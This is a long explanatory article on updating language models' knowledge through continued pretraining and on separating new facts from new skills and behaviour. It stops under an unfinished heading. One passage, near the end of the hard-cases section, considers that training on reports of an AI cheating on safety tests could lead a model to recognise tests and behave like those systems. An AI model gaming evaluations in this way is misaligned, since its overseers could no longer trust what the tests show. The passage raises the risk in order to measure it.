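# Knowledge refresh and skill acquisition in continued pretraining of language models

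## How a language model's knowledge ages and how it is brought up to date

A knowledge refresh gives an existing language model facts from after the date its training text ends. Developers can do this by training the model further on recent text. This training can also give the model new skills and change its behaviour, such as how readily it refuses requests. How well developers can separate these effects matters for how governments might regulate further training.

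A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ) over all the text, where wₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the weights. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them individually, and stores them in the same weights as grammar. For example, a news story that names the chair of the US Federal Reserve makes that name slightly more probable after similar wording, and after enough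 such stories the model completes the sentence correctly.

After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then adjusts the weights again to make the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, varied datasets so that it would acquire language capabilities, then gave it "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant that acts in line with the company's stated values.

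A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its pretraining text ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, puts the cutoff at June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the equivalent page for a competing model, gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates: the training data cutoff, when the text ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two coincide for Fable 5.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025. Such a gap is unsurprising because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly.

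Anthropic's Fable models also show that a new release can move the cutoff along with other things, or change other things and leave the cutoff where it was. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model came out on 9 June 2026 with a cutoff of January 2026. Fable 5.1 moved the cutoff forward by five months and, according to Anthropic, was also better at long coding jobs, multistep research and office documents. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a lower price, faster output and fewer blocked requests, with the cutoff still at June 2026. Anthropic's specifications leave open whether the company trained the older model further or began from a new one, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the better coding came with the newer text.

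### How answers decay

Researchers first measured ageing with perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p in the formula above. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. For *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained T5, a small Google model, on news from 2010 to 2018 and had it fill in blanked-out names and dates. Perplexity was 11.7 on held-out news from those years and 14.4 on news from 2019 and 2020. On a separate set of statements about who held which post or played for which team, the score for overlap with the right answer fell from 28.1 to 19.8.

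Higher perplexity need not mean worse answers to real questions, and developers of commercial models often do not release the probabilities needed to compute it. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, therefore built Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated automatically from daily news. Each day a pipeline of language models takes six articles from outlets such as CNN, CNBC and NPR, three at random and three on the day's most covered topics. It summarises each one, discards those that report no new event, and writes two yes/no questions and two multiple-choice questions as though the event had not yet happened, for example what the starting price range of a new phone will be. The pipeline then writes three wrong options for each multiple-choice question and scores every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether the answer was unavailable before publication. It keeps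 questions that score at least 13 out of 14. Four human annotators also reviewed sixty questions, and their consensus matched the pipeline's accept-or-reject decision 85% of the time, although they agreed only moderately with one another. The published analysis uses 31,510 questions dated from January 2020 to December 2024.

Because every question has a date, the same model can be tested on events before its cutoff, where the answer may be in its training text, and on events after it, which it has to forecast. Averaged over the models tested, accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, which is about chance. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Dai and colleagues report these as relative drops of 21.55% and 11.33%. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff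 and 18.5% a year after it.

Some of the average drop on yes/no questions, however, comes from models that increasingly declined to answer, which the scoring counts as wrong. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, ended at 36%, well below chance, largely for this reason. Accuracy was also already falling in the months before the cutoff, and of the five models with a known cutoff, only three declined faster after it than before, on either type of question. GPT-3.5, with the oldest cutoff of the five (September 2021), lost less accuracy per year than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, perhaps because Claude started much higher and had further to fall. *OKBench* (2025), an automated benchmark of current knowledge, notes that Daily Oracle tests prediction and does not focus on recall of past events. The slope after the cutoff therefore shows forecasts getting worse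 as the model's knowledge ages, and does not directly measure how often an old model misstates a settled fact.

Dai and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to let the model look things up. For each question, a search program picked the five most relevant articles, cut each to 512 words and gave them to the model. No archive included articles published later than the day before the event. More recent archives generally helped, and accuracy dropped soon after the date on which an archive ended. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, sometimes did worse with an archive older than its own cutoff than with no articles. Accuracy still declined over time in every variant. The team then gave the models the article each question came from, which turns forecasting into reading comprehension. Accuracy approached 90%, but for most models it was still lower on more recent articles.

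Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations had gone out of date and that only further pretraining would repair them. An example from Dhingra and colleagues suggests a plausible mechanism. A model with no training text in which Iota is a hurricane has trouble connecting a question about the 2020 hurricane season to a passage about damage from "Iota". But the Daily Oracle experiment did not refresh any model and test it again, so the conclusion remains an inference. Later articles may simply have produced harder questions, and the pipeline switched to newer question-writing models in the autumn of 2024. The experiment does support the narrower claim that, for the models of 2024, reading the right article removed most but not all of the problem. Whether the remaining decline persists in current models such as GPT-6 Astra, which come with web search as a standard tool,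 is an open question.

### Four ways to bring a model up to date

Retrieval, or looking facts up at the time of use, leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds a cost to each question instead of to training. Five articles of 512 words come to about 4,600 tokens at Anthropic's rate of roughly 555,000 words per million tokens. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, that adds a little under five cents to each question, before any search fee. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of updating methods, notes that retrieval is also the only method open to someone who uses a model through a company's interface and cannot change its weights. The survey rates retrieval suitable for facts and specialist knowledge, but unsuitable for teaching a model a new language. A system can also change a great deal in other ways while its weights stay fixed. *Continual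 Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory that persists between sessions and libraries of reusable skills that a system writes for itself.

Knowledge editing alters chosen facts by making a small, computed change to the weights, often in only a few layers of the model. It needs little computation, and Wang and colleagues credit it with precise control, but they do not consider it suitable for absorbing large bodies of text, which would include a month of world news.

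Continued pretraining resumes the original training on newer text. It can change every weight in the model, and the developer controls which facts go in only by choosing the text. Wang and colleagues list the lack of precise control and the heavy computing among its weaknesses. It still took far less computing than starting over in the one direct comparison that Dhingra and colleagues made on T5. They took a model trained on news up to 2018 and continued its training on a mixture, half from 2019 and half from the earlier years. After 10,000 steps it matched a model trained for 300,000 steps on all the years together. This required labeling every article with its year, as a prefix such as "year: 2014", and keeping old articles in the mixture. A model updated without the labels improved on 2019 but got worse on the older years, and training on 2019 alone made the model forget the earlier years.

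The thirtyfold figure understates the saving over training a model from scratch. Dhingra and colleagues started all their models, including the "retrained" one, from a public T5 checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that had already been through general pretraining, so the comparison leaves out the largest part of the computation. However, their T5 model had only about 770 million weights, which is very small by present standards, and the ratio may not hold for a frontier model.

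Training a new model from scratch is the most expensive way to update a language model's knowledge, because the weights start from random values and the developer must repeat all of pretraining and post-training. The new model has no earlier training to forget, and the developer can rebalance old and new text from the beginning. But if the training text spans many years, it still contains statements that contradict each other.

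### Facts to keep, replace and add

Continual knowledge learning is the research problem of keeping a model's knowledge of the world current through further training. Joel Jang and colleagues defined the problem in 2022 and, as Wang and colleagues recount, sorted facts into three kinds by how time affects them. Some facts stay true, such as the birthplace of a dead poet, and training should preserve them. Others become outdated, such as the name of a serving president, and need replacing. The rest are new, such as the result of an election held after the training cutoff, and need adding. A good refresh has to do all three at once, using raw text that isn't labelled by kind of fact.

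In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from February to August 2023 and sorted passages into unchanged, new and changed. They had GPT-3.5 write a separate set of questions for each class. Each question about a changed passage has an outdated and an updated answer. For example, if Alaska were a country, it would be the 16th largest in the world according to one snapshot and the 17th according to the next. The researchers then trained T5 on each month's changes in turn. Over the six months, the share of exact answers on unchanged facts fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. On changed facts, the model gave the old answer about as often as the new one (2.1% against 2.05% in the last month), and when it had to choose between the two, it picked the old one more than half the time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a training signal too weak to replace the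 old answer, most of all for numbers and dates.

These scores are very low and come from a single run of a small model, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but they do illustrate the problem. Retrieval did better on the same test. In the final month, a version of T5 that could consult the relevant Wikipedia passages gave the updated answer 21% of the time and the outdated one 4%.

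Replacing outdated facts is the awkward case because they were true when someone wrote them down, and the old text is still there. Dhingra and colleagues describe an averaging effect, in which a model that has read that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and also that he plays for the Lakers ends up with low confidence in either. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, their model without year labels answered Janet Yellen, who had left the post the year before, while the version with labels answered Jerome Powell. Presumably nobody wants the older fact erased, since a user may ask who held the post in 2016. "Replacing" here means training the model to attach each fact to its period and give the latest one by default, which is harder than swapping one name for another.

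Some proposals for controlling AI would ban systems that modify themselves, or ban any further training of existing models. Such a rule would still allow retrieval, but the weights could never be updated, so every model in use would age as described above. An exemption for training that only keeps, replaces and adds facts could avoid this, but only if developers can move a model's cutoff forward without also changing what the model can do and how it behaves.

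## What counts as a fact, a skill and a behaviour

An exemption for training that adds only facts requires a way to tell a new fact from a new skill or a change in behaviour. Training stores all three in the same weights, so workable definitions have to be based on what a model does when tested.

Here, a fact is a statement about the world that holds at a given date, such as who held an office in October 2026. A model knows the fact if it answers questions about it correctly without a document or search tool. A single right answer is weak evidence, because the model may have guessed or may be able to answer only one wording of the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) puts each question q to a model eight times and computes g(q) = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. A model "encodes" a fact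 if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that recreate the passage where the fact originally appeared. It "knows" the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all of four questions, which vary the wording and the direction. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band first played there.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Their test left out facts that change over time. A refresh has to replace those facts, so a test of a refresh would need to include them and put a date in each question.

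A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task on cases the model has not met before. Evaluators measure it by the success rate on new cases, since the model may have seen the answers to old ones. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs has almost certainly learned a method, even if it has also memorised some sums. Evaluators often borrow a formula from the statistics of human exams, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the case, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In this formula, more ability always raises the chance of success. A low score does not prove that the skill is missing, because a badly worded prompt can hide it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance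 (showing it).

A behaviour is what a model tends to do where it could do otherwise. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities, and they test them with choices easy enough that ability does not decide the outcome. In one of their illustrations, a system that favours red over blue has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does. Both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure, so the formula for success is shaped like a hill:

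P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. If the tendency can never be too strong for the task, b_u goes to infinity and the formula becomes the one for skills.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four tendencies (colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge) in six families of models. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. These traits are mild compared with ones such as deception. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds traits from psychometric work and notes that the EU's AI Code of Practice also suggests considering propensities.

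### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have long described the difference between a fact and a skill as the difference between knowing that and knowing how. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Teaching him a further maxim about applying maxims would not solve the problem, because he would need to know how to apply that one too. Ryle concluded that knowing how cannot be defined in terms of knowing that. A person shows that they know a rule of inference by reasoning well, and being able to recite the rule is neither necessary nor enough.

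Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that, on this view, Mary knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way she herself could swim. But someone could watch a swimmer, believe an instructor who says "you could swim like that", and still not know how to swim. Defenders answer that Mary must grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching does not supply. Critics find this notion obscure or suspect that it reintroduces the skill under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, held that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes it as highly contested.

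Testing models does not require settling this dispute. Both camps accept that somebody can memorise all the relevant statements and still fail at the task, which suggests a way to check what an old model lacks. The tester puts the new statement in the old model's prompt and sees whether it can then do the task. If it can, it lacked only a fact. If it still fails, it probably lacked a skill, although this inference is weaker because models, like those that Dai and colleagues tested, do not always make good use of what they have just read. This open-book test puts the model in the position of Ryle's chess player and requires no training.

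Another of Ryle's contrasts applies poorly to language models. He later wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", the former suddenly and the latter by degrees. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that people can learn procedures separately from facts. A language model learns both through the same pretraining, so how it learns something does not reveal whether that thing is a fact or a procedure.

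### Four meanings of "refresh"

"Refreshing" a model can mean training it on text from after its old cutoff, whatever that text contains. It can also mean the method of continuing pretraining on raw text with no further post-training, or the developer's purpose of bringing the model's facts up to date. Finally, it can mean a measured result, in which the model recalls newer facts while its skills and behaviour stay the same within a margin the developer fixed in advance.

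An update can be a refresh in some of these senses but not others. Suppose a developer continues pretraining on everything published in the first half of 2026, solely to update the model's facts, and the text includes lecture notes with thousands of solved exercises. The update is a refresh by data, method and purpose, but not by result if the model also gets better at algebra. Training on question-and-answer pairs about recent elections is a refresh by data and purpose, and may well be one by result, but not by method. Continued pretraining on recent program code, chosen to improve the model's programming, is a refresh by data and method but not by purpose.

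Published updates show the same mismatches. Kim and colleagues' monthly training on Wikipedia changes was a refresh by data, method and purpose, but not by result, because many outdated answers remained. Dhingra and colleagues kept older articles in their training mixture, so their recipe is not a refresh under a strict definition by data, which allows only text from after the cutoff. If, as Anthropic reports, Fable 5.1 is better at coding and also has a later cutoff, it is not a refresh by result. Outsiders cannot judge whether it is one by method or purpose.

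The definitions also differ in when anyone can apply them. An inspector could check the data and the method from a developer's records before training starts, but could check the result only afterwards, when the developer already has the new model.

### Six hard cases

Suppose the developer in each of the following six cases continues pretraining on ordinary documents published after the old cutoff. The definitions by data and by method classify all six as facts only, because neither depends on what the model learns. The definitions by purpose and by result differ more often.

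| New item | Mere fact by purpose? | Mere fact by result? |
|---|---|---|
| Election result | Yes | Yes |
| Changed law | Yes | Yes, if the model could already apply rules of that kind |
| New version of a programming library | Unclear, since the aim is usually working code | Yes, if the documentation alone lets the old model write working code |
| Newly published software flaw | Depends on the developer's aim | Yes on the open-book test, but success at real attacks may still rise |
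| New proof technique | Rarely | Yes for the theorem, doubtful for the technique |
| News reports about AI systems | Yes | Only if tests of choice show no change |

An election result is easy to classify as a fact. A model trained on it can recite who won, and an older model given the winner's name in its prompt can work out the consequences, such as who will now appoint the ministers. Learning the result doesn't make a model better at new cases of any kind of task, except questions that depend on the result.

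A change in the law is similar when only a number changes. If a legislature raises the turnover at which a business must register for sales tax, the model needs one new figure. Its answers then change for many businesses it has never read about, so its score on unseen cases would rise, although it could already compare a turnover with a threshold. Under the open-book test, this gain correctly counts as a fact. It might not if a law replaced the threshold with a new standard such as "reasonable economic dependence", which courts then develop case by case. Applying that standard well could take practice that a model doesn't get from reading the statute. A new law can also change what a model refuses. A model that declines to help with crimes will start declining to help with things that were legal last year, while its general tendency to refuse help with crimes stays the same.

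With a new version of a programming library (a package of ready-made code that other programs use), the fact and the skill are closely linked. The fact may be that a function has been renamed, and a model that doesn't know the new name writes programs that crash. Training on the new version therefore raises scores on programming tasks that use it, and the developer would probably describe the purpose as both better code and up-to-date facts. If the old model writes working programs once the documentation is in its prompt, the training supplied facts. But some versions change how programmers structure their work, and most text about a new version consists of other people's programs, which can teach more than names.

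A public notice of a software flaw typically gives the affected product and versions, the general type of mistake and the update that fixes it. A model can recite all this without any new skill. But if it already knows how to attack software of that kind, the notice may be all it needs to succeed more often against machines without the update. The same notice helps a model that defends those machines. The notice still rightly counts as a fact under the open-book test, because the old model could do as much with the notice in its prompt. A fact in this sense can therefore make a model more dangerous, which is a problem for any proposal to exempt facts because they seem harmless.

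A paper with a new proof technique contains a theorem, which is a fact, and a method for proving others, which is meant to be a skill. A model that can describe the technique but never uses it successfully is like Ryle's pupil, who accepts every premise and rule of an argument but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Written procedures can help. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of adding short, purpose-written paragraphs to models' prompts, some stating facts and others describing how to proceed. Both kinds raised scores, and the procedural paragraphs raised them more across tasks and model families. If a model can prove new theorems once it has the paper in its prompt, the technique counts as information under the open-book test, much as Stanley and Williamson would have it. It would count as a skill under a test on unseen theorems before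 and after training. Where the two tests conflict, as they do here, it seems safer to follow the test on unseen theorems, since a model that has absorbed the technique can use it without being given the paper. Whether a model absorbs the technique by training on such a paper depends on which documents teach reasoning.

News reports about AI systems may change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. A report that a model cheated on a safety test, or a description of how evaluators run that test, contains facts and teaches no obvious skill. But the model being trained is also an AI system, and after training it may recognise the test or act more like the systems in the reports. Recall and skill tests could both give the expected results even if this happened, so only a test of the model's choices before and after training can detect it.

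### How a fact score can rise without new facts

Even with clear definitions, a test meant to measure one of the three notions often measures another. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers, raises scores on plain factual questions. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short, hard questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks who wrote, made, released or married a named thing or person. They sampled 100 answers to each question and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items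 from n.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. If reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, the gap between pass@k with and without reasoning should have closed as k grew, but it often widened. The gain also didn't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need a single step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that the more complex ones benefited more, although there were few of these and the confidence intervals were wide.

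One experiment tested why reasoning helps by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the phrase helped less, which suggests that the extra computation matters regardless of the words. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler lowered accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified. Full reasoning reached about 28% and 57% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so filler seems to account for much of the gain in single answers.

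The content of the reasoning matters as well. The researchers extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model then recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For example, it correctly named the tenth king of Nepal once it had a list of the other kings. Recalling related facts can also mislead the model when some of them are false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of reasoning texts containing only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions explain part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared texts for the same question.

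A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning, add no new documents, and see its fact score go up. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. A before-and-after comparison needs the same reasoning setting for both models. Questions about events after the old model's cutoff also help, because the old model can only guess at the answers, though reasoning may improve its guesses.

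### How a skill score can rise without new skills

Familiarity causes the opposite error. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, with twelve questions for each. Some questions ask for something stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or other inference. Each article also has ten fictitious versions, which replace the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same type. Rules keep each version consistent, so that casualty figures still add up to their total and events stay in order. The original and fictitious versions require the same reasoning.

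Nine models answered the questions with the article provided. On reasoning questions whose answer changes with the names and numbers, all nine did significantly worse on the fictitious articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any question type was 15.7 points, on inference questions, for the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best, but its accuracy across all questions fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which multiplied its error rate by 1.78. Models that reason at length also did worse on the fictitious articles. OLMo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of the small model, was much more accurate than the Instruct version on both kinds of article, but its gap was 2.38 points wider.

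The models rarely just recited what they remembered. When they got a reasoning question wrong on a fictitious article, their answer matched the one for the real article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Tighidet and colleagues leave open how familiarity helps. Accuracy fell as the share of invented names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as more were replaced. An outdated model meets a similar mixture in current news, where familiar people hold positions it does not associate with them.

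A refresh could therefore raise a model's score on questions about recent documents without improving its reasoning. *MemoReason* did not update any model, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect is probably smaller for a few months of news than for topics as well covered as the Apollo programme. Fictitious documents can avoid this problem, because invented people and dates should be equally unfamiliar to the old and new models.

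New knowledge can look like a change in behaviour on a test. For example, a model may answer "I don't know" to a question about a recent event, while its refreshed version answers correctly. A test that counts "I don't know" replies will rate the refreshed model as less cautious, although only its facts have changed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing tests for mixing tendency with ability in this way. Questions about events after both models' cutoffs would avoid this, since neither model can know the answer.

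## What continued pretraining on later text changes

Several teams have compared models' recall and skills before and after continued pretraining on later text, which is the comparison needed to judge a refresh by its result. They disagree about how much a model loses, largely because they trained on different kinds of text and for different lengths of time.

The usual worry about continued pretraining is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces research on it to at least McCloskey and Cohen (1989). The training loss is computed only on the current batch of text, so an update that stores something new can disturb knowledge or skills that the batch doesn't involve.

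The common remedy is replay, also called rehearsal, in which the developer mixes some of the earlier training text into the new text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes it as simple, widely used and often effective. Dhingra and colleagues used a form of replay when they trained T5 on a mixture of old and new articles.

### Six open models trained past their cutoffs

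*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far to a real refresh. It used six models with public weights, namely the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 (1 and 7 billion weights), Meta's Llama (1, 3 and 8 billion) and Google's Gemma-3-1B. Gemma's cutoff is August 2024 and the others' is December 2023. The new text ran from March 2024 (mid-August for Gemma) to June 2025 and came from FineWeb-Edu, a version of the public web archive Common Crawl filtered for educational pages. A strict filter left 6 billion tokens and a looser one left 40 billion.

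This is very little training compared with the models' original pretraining. A standard estimate of the computing needed is 6 × N × D FLOP (single arithmetic operations), where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, 6 billion tokens take about 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.04% of the 7.2 × 10²³ used in the original pretraining. One machine with eight graphics processors was enough for every experiment. On the two models that the team checked partway through, scores stopped improving within the first third of the run.

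To measure recall, the researchers split the questions in Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from daily news, at each model's cutoff. They scored answers with Macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is how often the model was right when it gave that answer, and R is how often the model gave that answer when it was the correct one. Macro-F1 is the average over the possible answers, so a model that overuses one answer scores lower. The answer is yes for 53.4% of the true/false questions from before the end of 2023. A model that always said yes would be right on 53.4% of them but would have a Macro-F1 of only 0.35.

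| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change in Macro-F1, events after the cutoff | Change in Macro-F1, events before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | about 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | about 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | about 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

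The mean gain was 0.043 on events after the cutoff and 0.027 on events before it. Both gains are statistically significant in a paired test across the six models (p = 0.031 and 0.034). OLMo2-7B gained the most, mainly on true/false questions about events after the cutoff, where its Macro-F1 rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.62. On multiple-choice questions, its Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

These gains are modest and slightly overstated, because the team tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best one. When they retrained two of the models, scores after the cutoff changed by 0.012 and 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table could be noise. The same recipe also raised scores both before and after the cutoff for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, although the researchers had to assume a cutoff date because Alibaba does not publish one.

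Öncel and colleagues suspect that the more text a model has already seen for its size, the less it learns from a refresh. Leaving out Llama-3.1-8B, the gains after the cutoff fall steadily as tokens per weight rise. With six models the correlation is not significant (−0.63, p ≈ 0.16), and the models also differ in architecture and training data. The team presents the trend as a pattern to check on other models.

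### How much of the gain was new facts

The models improved on older events even though their original training text already covered them. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to repeated pages. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, and often the pages had not changed, so the new text repeats a good deal of the old text. Alternatively, the models may simply have become better at answering this kind of question.

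The researchers ran two further tests of whether the models had gained mainly by memorising pages. They first wrote extra questions from articles that they knew were in the training text. If memorisation were the main cause, the models should have gained much more on these questions than on Daily Oracle, where only about 1% of questions come from such articles, but the gains were similar. The researchers then wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl they had trained on. The models could not have read about those events, but five of the six still improved after continued pretraining, and the mean gain across all six was 0.028.

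That is about two-thirds of the mean gain after the cutoff, and recall of the events themselves cannot account for it. Some of it may come from fresher background knowledge, because a model that knows who currently leads a company or a country can make better guesses about next month. Some may come from getting better at answering questions in general, which is closer to a skill. The results by period suggest that the balance between the two differs between models. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on all the new text at once, it gained 0.002 on 2020–2023, 0.027 on the first half of 2024, 0.049 on the second half and 0.084 on the first half of 2025. A general improvement should have raised scores on the older years too, so fresher knowledge is the better explanation for Llama-3.2-3B. OLMo2-1B gained 0.05 both before and after its cutoff, which looks more like a general improvement.

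### Whether skills stayed the same

The team measured each model's general ability with thirteen standard tests before and after the extra training. These included school science questions, everyday common sense, reading comprehension, arithmetic and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Every model's average accuracy stayed within 0.01 of its starting value.

The researchers used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test cannot confirm that two models are the same. A small or noisy experiment may show no significant difference even when one exists. Let d be the true mean change in accuracy and δ a margin small enough not to matter, here 0.01. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least δ, and they pass only if the data reject both a loss that large (d ≤ −δ) and a gain that large (d ≥ δ). Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same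 as finding that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval ran from −0.001 to +0.007, so the models passed.

That result is an average over thirteen tests, so scores on individual tests could still have changed a lot. Öncel and colleagues report that eleven of the tests stayed within 0.02 on every model, that ARC-Challenge (the harder of two sets of school science questions) rose on all six, and that CommonsenseQA (everyday common sense) fell by as much as 0.06. Their full results, rounded to two decimals, are less consistent. ARC-Challenge rose by 0.04 on OLMo2-1B and 0.03 on Llama-3.2-3B but did not change on OLMo2-7B or Llama-3.2-1B. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-1B fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The same model rose from 0.62 to 0.72 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and OLMo2-7B fell from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic.

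OLMo2-1B gained ten points on BoolQ and lost about seven on CommonsenseQA, but its average moved by only one point, which hides both changes. The researchers interpret the CommonsenseQA drop as a local loss, concentrated in the OLMo2 family, which also gained heavily on the news questions. If they are right, the models that learn the most new facts may also change most in their other abilities. A stricter equivalence test would set a margin for each skill that matters, and on these figures OLMo2-1B would exceed the margin on both BoolQ and CommonsenseQA.

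### Answers gained and answers lost

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Öncel and colleagues counted how many answers in each set of questions went from wrong to right (acquisition) and from right to wrong (forgetting). The change in accuracy is the difference between the two. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on true/false questions about events after its cutoff, 16.0% of all its answers went from wrong to right and 14.2% went from right to wrong. Its accuracy rose by less than two points, although nearly a third of its answers had changed.

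The pattern held across 191 pairs of figures from different models, learning rates and sets of text. Runs that gained more answers also lost more, and the line that fits best is:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

If a refresh corrects 20% of all answers, the line predicts that it will spoil 0.60 × 20% + 2.5% = 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. If a is the share of answers corrected, the predicted gains and losses are equal when a = 0.60a + 0.025, which gives a = 6.25%. A refresh that corrects fewer answers than that should, on average, spoil more than it corrects. In 82% of the runs, the refresh corrected more answers than it spoiled.

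The line is a rough summary, since acquisition accounts for a little under half of the variation in forgetting (a correlation of 0.68). OLMo2-7B did much better than the line predicts on older true/false questions, gaining 26.0% and losing 9.3%. This model's figures need caution, though, because they imply a rise of 16.7 points, while the same paper elsewhere reports accuracy rising from 62% to 69%.

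The researchers attribute the coupling to the weights that facts share, since plain continued pretraining has no way to protect the facts worth keeping. Guessing could produce much the same pattern. If a model guessed at every true/false question, independently before and after the update, about a quarter of its answers would change from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong, even though it had learned and forgotten nothing. Several of these models score close to chance on the true/false questions, so some of the apparent forgetting is probably just lucky guesses that changed. Calderon and colleagues' method of asking each question eight times, in several wordings, would help distinguish these from forgotten facts.

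### The same text at two learning rates

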